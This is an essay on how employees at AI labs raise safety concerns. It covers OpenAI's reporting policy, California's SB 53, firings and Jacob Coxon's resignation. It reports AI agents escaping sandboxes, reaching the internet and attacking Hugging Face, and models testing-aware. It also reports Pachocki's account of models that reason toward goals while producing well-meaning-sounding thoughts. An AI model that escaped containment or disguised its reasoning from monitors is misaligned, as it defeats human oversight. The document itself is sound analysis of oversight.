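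OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also describes how the company changed its mind about the cause. OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Misalignment calls for changes to training as well as better containment, and OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

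The most important change for objections is a time limit. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The new rule shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue; in May it would have fallen on whoever wanted to stop. This puts a junior employee who is worried but not certain in a much stronger position.

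The rule was tested in September, when a model in training got out of its sandbox and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training for a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The summer's security upgrades had not prevented the escape. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

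That is about two hours longer than the August rule allows, unless the staff on duty had concluded that the alarm was false. They may have believed that the shutdown had worked. Either way, the teams did not pause within half an hour, about a month after OpenAI told the public that they would.

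## Raising a concern from inside a lab

OpenAI's 30-minute rule starts with an automated alarm, but no alarm goes off when a manager drops a test from the schedule, so someone on the staff has to object. A safety concern is an insider's stated belief that a model, decision or practice creates a serious risk that the company isn't handling properly. It becomes whistleblowing when the insider discloses specific non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making, and many reasonable concerns about AI don't qualify.

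### Colleagues and managers

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends that staff first raise most safety concerns in research discussions, launch reviews and similar meetings, because judging these concerns takes a lot of context. Employees can raise anything this way, and the person listening can often fix the problem the same day.

Conversation sometimes changes company policy too. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes that shift more to what it sees in its own technology, and political pressure was growing anyway, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved. They have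 leverage that a contractor testing models for dangerous behaviour lacks, because they are scarce enough to command pay packages that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

A spoken objection also leaves little evidence if the employer later punishes the person who made it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because someone whose job is to raise concerns will usually have raised one recently.

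### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that June, he said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. He said HR then gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

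OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He agreed that he had sent a brainstorming document about safety to three outside researchers for comment, but said that this was normal practice at the company and that he had removed anything sensitive. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign. Mowshowitz puts this refusal at the top of his summary of the case in *OpenAI #8*.

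Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. OpenAI replied in July, when a spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security.

Both sides therefore accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns, but they disagree about whether OpenAI fired him for raising them. He had a grievance, but his account is specific enough to check, because a formal warning should exist in writing. The spokeswoman denied his account of the dismissal but did not address the warning. If he is right about the warning, OpenAI punished an employee for telling its directors about a security weakness, whatever its reason for firing him. But he gave OpenAI a separate reason to dismiss him by sending a document outside the company.

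Internal chat channels reach more people than a memo, but they also leave a record that the employer controls. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has collected cases of AI and technology workers who spoke up. In one case, which AIWI dates to February 2026, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the information. An employee who complains in a chat channel may therefore become an obvious suspect if a similar complaint later appears in a newspaper.

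### OpenAI's formal policy

OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting system, the Integrity Line, since April 2024, and first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The current version of the policy dates from 12 January 2026. It covers employees, contractors and interns, and separates misconduct from AI safety concerns.

Misconduct at OpenAI means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An employee can report it to a manager, the compliance, legal or personnel teams, or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, then assigns an investigator who collects documents and interviews people. The employee hears back within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may check 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether anyone has punished the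 employee for reporting.

At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in testing before a launch. Compliance staff review these reports with technical experts and can pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the review can end, even if the employee still thinks the decision is dangerous.

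Treating safety concerns differently from misconduct makes some sense. Researchers often disagree about risk, and a compliance officer can't settle whether a model is safe the way an investigator can settle whether someone forged an expense claim. But the distinction means that how an employee labels a report matters. OpenAI counts *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an employee with evidence that someone knowingly skipped a required test should report it as misconduct and ask for an investigation. An employee who reports the same facts as a safety concern may get only a review.

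OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used their rights under the policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include attempted dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and harassment, and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. Employees need only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The definition is broad, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish someone would probably describe the punishment that way.

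AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab and finds that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The improvements include the deadlines, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, in late 2025 that its policy had none. AIWI's main remaining complaint is about enforcement. Most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at any time, and they may be unable to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate.

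### The other labs

Around the end of 2025, Anthropic released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised one in the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff would be able to notify the responsible scaling officer anonymously and send reports about the officer's conduct to directors, and Anthropic would protect anyone who made a report. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

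Under a policy of this kind, employees can only report breaches of the company's own framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training, so employees can no longer report it for breaching that commitment. An employee who thinks the company is following its rules, but that the rules are weak, has nothing to report under this policy.

Anthropic's general whistleblowing policy seems to be broader, although the company had not published it when it answered the institute's survey in late 2025. Anthropic said the policy covered safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken, as well as misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, the public or evaluators. An employee who thought Anthropic had understated its research speed-up in the August risk report could have used the provision on misleading statements. OpenAI did not list such statements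 among the concerns its policy covered.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policies covered every type of concern on the survey's list, including misleading statements. Outsiders can't check this, because Google has published only a general code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation. xAI said its unpublished policy covered only violations of law, set no deadlines and didn't list specific banned forms of retaliation. It has said publicly that employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the institute couldn't find in public. In late January 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) still listed all three companies' whistleblowing policies as unpublished.

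### The board

Directors can overrule management, so an employee with a concern about management may want to go to them, but they are hard to reach. OpenAI told the institute that employees could report to a director or board committee, yet its January policy lists neither among the places to take a complaint. AIWI also found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome of a complaint to appeal to the Safety and Security Committee. A concern normally reaches that committee only if compliance staff pass it on.

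An employee can still write to a director directly, as Aschenbrenner did, or stop one in a corridor, as someone did about the GPT-4 test in India. OpenAI's directors learned something important that way, so it can work, but only if a director will listen and the employee is willing to annoy the chief executive.

### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law with whistleblower protections written for AI. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct it.

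The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk here means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the catastrophic threshold when they compare SB 53 with federal proposals, but the second ground may prove more useful. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in that framework can also break the law.

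SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and may exclude an engineer who finds a problem by chance. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. Other employees may be able to rely on an older California law, but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking.

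SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. If the January dismissal had involved a disclosure covered by SB 53, OpenAI would have had to prove its explanation to that standard.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report on disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI has the channel, but AIWI points out that the company's policy doesn't explicitly commit it to the monthly updates or quarterly reports. OpenAI may provide both in practice.

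Regulators fail differently from managers, because they may have the power to act but lack the staff to understand a complaint about reinforcement learning. They can still have an effect. In April 2025, as Fortune reported, former OpenAI employees joined an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and cited its discussions with both offices. Many others had pressed for the same thing, so the former employees can claim only part of the credit.

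### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. They can report to their employer or directly to a public authority. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and former employees, a much longer list than California's law covers. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025.

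The directive is also the only one of these laws that expressly protects some disclosures to the press, though it does little for employees in San Francisco. It protects employees who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

Britain never adopted the directive, although Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that many of its protections still apply there because the EU passed it before Brexit. Britain has its own law from 1998, which protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. This matters because Google DeepMind is based in London, and the law gives staff there a better starting point than most of their colleagues in California.

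### Congress

OpenAI lists Congress among the outside authorities employees can report to without telling the company. Legislators can hold hearings and demand documents, but an individual member can't order a lab to repeat a test. Companies can also delay or avoid answering legislators' questions. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion article, cites a congressman's complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents involving its agents. Koch founded AIWI, so he is an advocate in this dispute.

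Federal law offers AI employees little specific protection. The statute that protects people who report public dangers applies to government staff, and private-sector laws usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Even under those laws, employees who first report a problem inside their company can be left unprotected. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect people who haven't reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

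The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken and the danger fell short of California's catastrophic threshold. It would also stop employers from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

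Neither has become law. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They left whistleblower protections out of their minimum demands but said the issue also deserved attention. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. If the override covered the employment provisions of California's SB 53 and Congress didn't replace them, lab staff would have less protection than they do now.

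### Outside safety groups and the press

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers replied in an open letter that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required.

The three researchers' cases differ. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said publicly that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. According to the letter described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Koch reports that Wang's case involved an executive's email, which Wang said she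 had opened by accident because of an IT error and reported within minutes.

OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it hasn't published the evidence, and outsiders don't know exactly what the researchers shared. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which the company has good reason to keep secret after its own agents broke into it. But Korbak's job was to give METR information, and outsiders can't fairly say whether OpenAI fired whistleblowers or careless employees without knowing what it had told him not to share.

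The law is clearer than the facts of the dismissals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that the law protects Californian employees who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, agrees that the three probably wouldn't qualify for protection. Bullock also thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, because any employee could then pass trade secrets to an organisation of their choice and call it safety work. But labs increasingly invite outside evaluators, who depend on staff talking to them freely. The researchers warned that the dismissals would make colleagues more afraid to speak, and that could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

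OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct, but its answer to the Future of Life Institute obscured this. The institute asked whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders, including journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels failed. OpenAI chose "Full", but in its note it mentioned only government agencies.

### A skipped test

Suppose an OpenAI employee in San Francisco, whose job is to assess catastrophic risk, learns that her team released a model without running a planned test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. She thinks this was reckless but not illegal.

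She may be wrong about the law. If OpenAI's published framework promised the test, skipping it may have breached SB 53, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did. If the test appeared only in an internal plan, she has to base her report on the danger itself, which is harder because a missing test result doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The federal bill would lower the threshold for harm, but she would still need grounds to believe there is a specific danger.

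| Who hears it | If the framework promised the test | If only an internal plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53 and OpenAI's policy | OpenAI's policy |
| Compliance or the Integrity Line | OpenAI's policy, and probably SB 53 | OpenAI's policy |
| A director | Probably SB 53 | Uncertain |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 and OpenAI's policy | OpenAI's policy; SB 53 only with evidence of catastrophic danger |
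| A member of Congress | OpenAI's policy; SB 53 uncertain | OpenAI's policy |
| METR or a journalist, without permission | None | None |

Her best course is to see a lawyer first, then make a dated written report through the Integrity Line, citing the sentence in the framework. If someone skipped the test deliberately, she should call it misconduct. A hurried test like GPT-4o's would give her a weaker case, since OpenAI promises no minimum testing time.

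### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leaving the company doesn't necessarily free an employee to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so the public couldn't know why former employees were so quiet.

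Daniel Kokotajlo, who later disclosed the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign the agreement. According to AIWI, he risked losing equity worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites an estimate from the forum LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions, some of them signed by Altman. He may have signed them without reading closely, but his signature makes it harder to believe that he didn't know. Within days OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

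The threat worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, so silence from people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had no concerns. In July, insiders also complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever barring such reports. When it published its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) restated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

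### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) notes that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories made four demands. Companies should stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by taking away vested equity. They should set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted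 that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

Critics objected that the letter gave few details about the risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raises this objection in its title. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, criticises the signatories for seeming more worried about a document they had signed than about bias, misinformation or loss of control.

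The signatories could answer that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details. That answer can't be tested, because someone with nothing to disclose could say the same. The letter is good evidence that thirteen people thought the reporting channels were inadequate, and the exit agreements had just proved them largely right. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were. Kokotajlo's disclosure about India was far more informative, because Microsoft could check it.

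OpenAI has since met some of the demands. It has dropped its standard non-disparagement clause, and staff can report anonymously to the company and freely to regulators. It hasn't accepted the fourth demand, as its treatment of media leaks shows. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that when the three researchers published their letter in October 2026, the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement defending its decision.

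### Do employees use and trust these channels?

No major lab publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. *AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that a large share of the current and former insiders interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's system. One survey respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences for using them, rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions are probably more worried than most, so these accounts show that some insiders distrust the procedures but not how many do.

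Figures from other industries need similar care. AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees try internal channels first, so they would make up most of the cases even if going outside were just as risky. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first raised the matter internally, according to its 2021 report, but that figure leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem.

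AIWI's own collection has the same gap. All six of its named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going public, though several worked at companies such as Tesla and Facebook and raised concerns that weren't about frontier AI. In the other 16 cases, insiders spoke anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, with six cases concerning OpenAI and five xAI. Journalists don't hear about concerns that managers resolve informally, so the collection can't show how often internal channels work.

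A lab with many internal reports may be no worse than one with few. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. If a lab of several thousand people received no safety reports in a year, that would suggest that staff didn't know about the reporting channel or were afraid to use it.

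The most useful figures would be the number of safety reports, the share that changed a decision, and how many of the people who made them still worked at the lab a year later. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, slightly more than half published some statistics on whistleblowing. Large frontier developers in California should already have part of this information, because SB 53 requires them to give their officers and directors a quarterly account of the reports they receive.

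## Reading resignations and public warnings

Labs don't publish what their staff report internally, so the public mostly learns about employees' worries when someone resigns and explains why, or when a current employee speaks up. When reading any such statement, it helps to ask what exactly the speaker alleges, what they could observe, what they lost by speaking, and what they still stand to gain.

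Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test case because he answered most of these questions himself in interviews. Coxon, 27, announced it in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, and the first had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million.

The size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites research on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This happens with both true and false claims. Coxon attributed the response to timing, since he posted soon after AI models had escaped from their test environments.

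### What Coxon alleged

Some of Coxon's claims were about what other people think. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He also forecast that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

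*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that his complaints about the two companies differed. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly.

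Coxon does not accuse anyone here of breaking a law or a safety framework. In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process" in the future. Someone who read only his first post could easily have assumed he had seen this happen. His two statements about Anthropic are consistent only if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant.

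He also proposed a remedy, which some of his critics missed. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports his view that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, according to The Bhutanese's reprint of *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

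### What he could observe

Coxon worked on pretraining, where staff can see early on how much better the next model is getting. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly describes him as a former safety researcher, a job that would have given him direct knowledge of safety tests and perhaps of how managers responded to them.

This makes him a good witness to the speed of progress, which was one of his two reasons for leaving. The other was that things were "not under control", and he had less of an advantage over outsiders in judging that. He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave, and the incident he discussed, the attack on Hugging Face, was public knowledge. He told Axios that models knowing they are being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", but the labs also report this in their publications.

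Coxon had spent three years at the two labs, but only four months of that at Anthropic. Some people dispute the four months, and paddo cites both a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July and critics who say he was there for six weeks. Coxon's own figure is consistent with his statement that his shares vested after six months and he had two months to go.

So he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. But he told TIME that leaks had made people at OpenAI guarded, and that its executives' true views were harder to work out. His claim about executives' private fears therefore probably rests mainly on Anthropic, where he had spent the least time.

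Other people at Anthropic supported him on this point. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there working on AI oversight, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) quotes a former colleague, Will DePue, describing him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. DePue's description weakens Coxon's standing as an authority on the danger but makes his account more useful as evidence of what ordinary researchers at these companies think.

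| Coxon's claim | Could he observe it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is speeding up | Yes, through his work on pretraining | METR's measurements at Anthropic |
| Colleagues fear extinction | Yes, in conversation | Hubinger, Marks and Benton agree |
| Executives say less than they fear | Partly, and mainly at Anthropic | Marks's remark about senior staff |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | No | Other people's estimates |
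| Both labs are acting irresponsibly | Partly | Depends on whether racing is itself irresponsible |

### What leaving cost him

A costly signal is an act that costs more for someone who doesn't believe the message than for someone who does. Coxon's resignation before any of his Anthropic shares had vested is a reasonable example. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares were worth $1 million. Someone who thought AI was safe would give up the full million by leaving. Someone who saw an even chance that everybody would die before he could spend it would give up only half a million in expectation. The resignation is therefore some evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote.

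The evidence isn't overwhelming, because the believer's cost in this example is still half the unbeliever's. But Coxon could have waited until November, collected the shares and published the same posts. He had a good financial reason to wait, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion.

Leaving the industry may have been a greater sacrifice for him than the shares. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he said he was leaving it altogether, which for a researcher with his experience could mean giving up years of very high pay, though he could go back. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, because most of his family's wealth was at stake.

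Even a very large sacrifice can only show that someone is sincere, since many people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### What he could still gain

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. That appears to be true, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, which was preparing for a stock-market listing. If alarming talk makes AI companies more valuable, as some critics believe, his posts could have raised the value of that equity. However, he criticised OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, so promoting the shares seems an unlikely motive.

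He has more obviously gained a public career. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, which paddo says appeared 18 minutes before his posts. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he has talked about producing independent commentary on AI, or working for an auditor or a transparency organisation if things go well. A commentator on AI danger needs people to stay interested in AI danger, so his future statements may deserve a little more caution than his first ones. Arranging publicity in advance isn't suspicious, though, because anyone who believed that millions of lives were at risk would want people to listen.

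### A warning without documents

Critics mainly complained that Coxon's posts contained no proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails or an example of decision-makers disregarding a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed no non-public information about the practices that worried him.

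Krietzberg is right, although Axios's headline called Coxon a whistleblower. The law would probably not have protected Coxon if he had given confidential documents to the press, so he had a reason to withhold any he might have had.

The Next Web replies on Coxon's behalf that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. A secret memo would add little to this claim, because the labs openly describe themselves as being in a race and Anthropic has already dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally.

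This reply works for the claim about a race, but not for the claim that OpenAI's staff haven't taken the stakes to heart, which outsiders can't check without examples, or for any suggestion that a particular decision was reckless. Regulators can investigate a specific failure, such as a skipped test, but can do little about a company's general atmosphere. Coxon's posts can support an argument for rules that bind every company, but it would be unfair to use them to penalise Anthropic.

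### Hubinger and Marks

Several people who agreed with Coxon kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made two claims in his reply, and the less noticed one is better evidence. The more noticed one, that there is a more than 10% chance AI kills everyone within a decade, is a personal judgement. Many researchers outside the labs had reached similar numbers without secret information. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

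The survey's figure rose to 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the survey's because his covers only ten years and the survey set no deadline, but people's answers to such questions are very rough.

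Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He is very well placed to know, since he is one of the people who would have to produce that plan, and the admission is embarrassing for his own department. Marks was similarly frank about current techniques, writing that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

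Anthropic could test Marks's claim about senior employees by asking its staff how likely they think a catastrophe is and sorting the answers by seniority. It could have included the question when it surveyed staff about AI's abilities in August. Until it asks, readers have only one manager's impression of colleagues.

Neither man seems to have suffered much for speaking. On 13 September their chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. An employee who says what his boss also believes isn't risking very much, even if he says it first, so his willingness to speak is weaker evidence of conviction.

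### Pachocki's reasons

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* two days before Coxon resigned. The essay is more useful than a probability estimate because he gives reasons that an outsider can examine.

Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment and value alignment. A model has goal alignment if it tries to do the task it is given, and value alignment if it sticks to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it is in an unfamiliar situation. He is more concerned about value alignment in the long run, because models increasingly work in conditions unlike their training and need to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

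Pachocki describes two main methods of training models to behave well. The first is to reward actions that follow a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covers, and nobody can cover them all. The second is to build on what a model learned in pretraining, for example by giving it texts that encourage aligned behaviour. But later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its principles. It may still produce thoughts that sound well intentioned while reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another developer's model.

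Since no satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalise, he says that checking its behaviour is arguably even more important than the training methods. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's written reasoning. It hid this reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, partly to stop competitors copying it but mainly to avoid pressure to make it look presentable. As that check weakens, he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to slow progress more and more. He hopes that adding programs that analyse a model's internal activity will help.

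Pachocki therefore argues that if developers can't predict how a more capable model will behave and are also losing their best way of watching it, they should slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Someone could accept his account of monitoring but reject this conclusion by arguing that alignment is improving as fast as capabilities. Pachocki himself says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but warns that progress in alignment may not keep far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. He gives no measurements of either.

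He also makes the case for continuing. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, first in computer security and later against dangers such as engineered pathogens. He warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

### Do executives warn against their own interests?

People rightly give more weight to an admission that hurts the speaker, and Pachocki's remarks about monitoring are an admission of this kind.

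Other parts of his essay suit OpenAI. The company sells the powerful AI that he says defenders will need. He says it steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think the field should greatly accelerate such research. Nolan reported that on 28 August, nine days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold off on further scaling when needed, and it had paused some training that summer. But he didn't say what would trigger the next pause, so readers can't hold the company to his promise.

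Calls for rules that bind everyone are also less risky for a company than they look, because it loses ground only if it stops while its rivals continue. Axios reported that on the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't. An executive risks very little by asking for a slowdown that the government has already ruled out.

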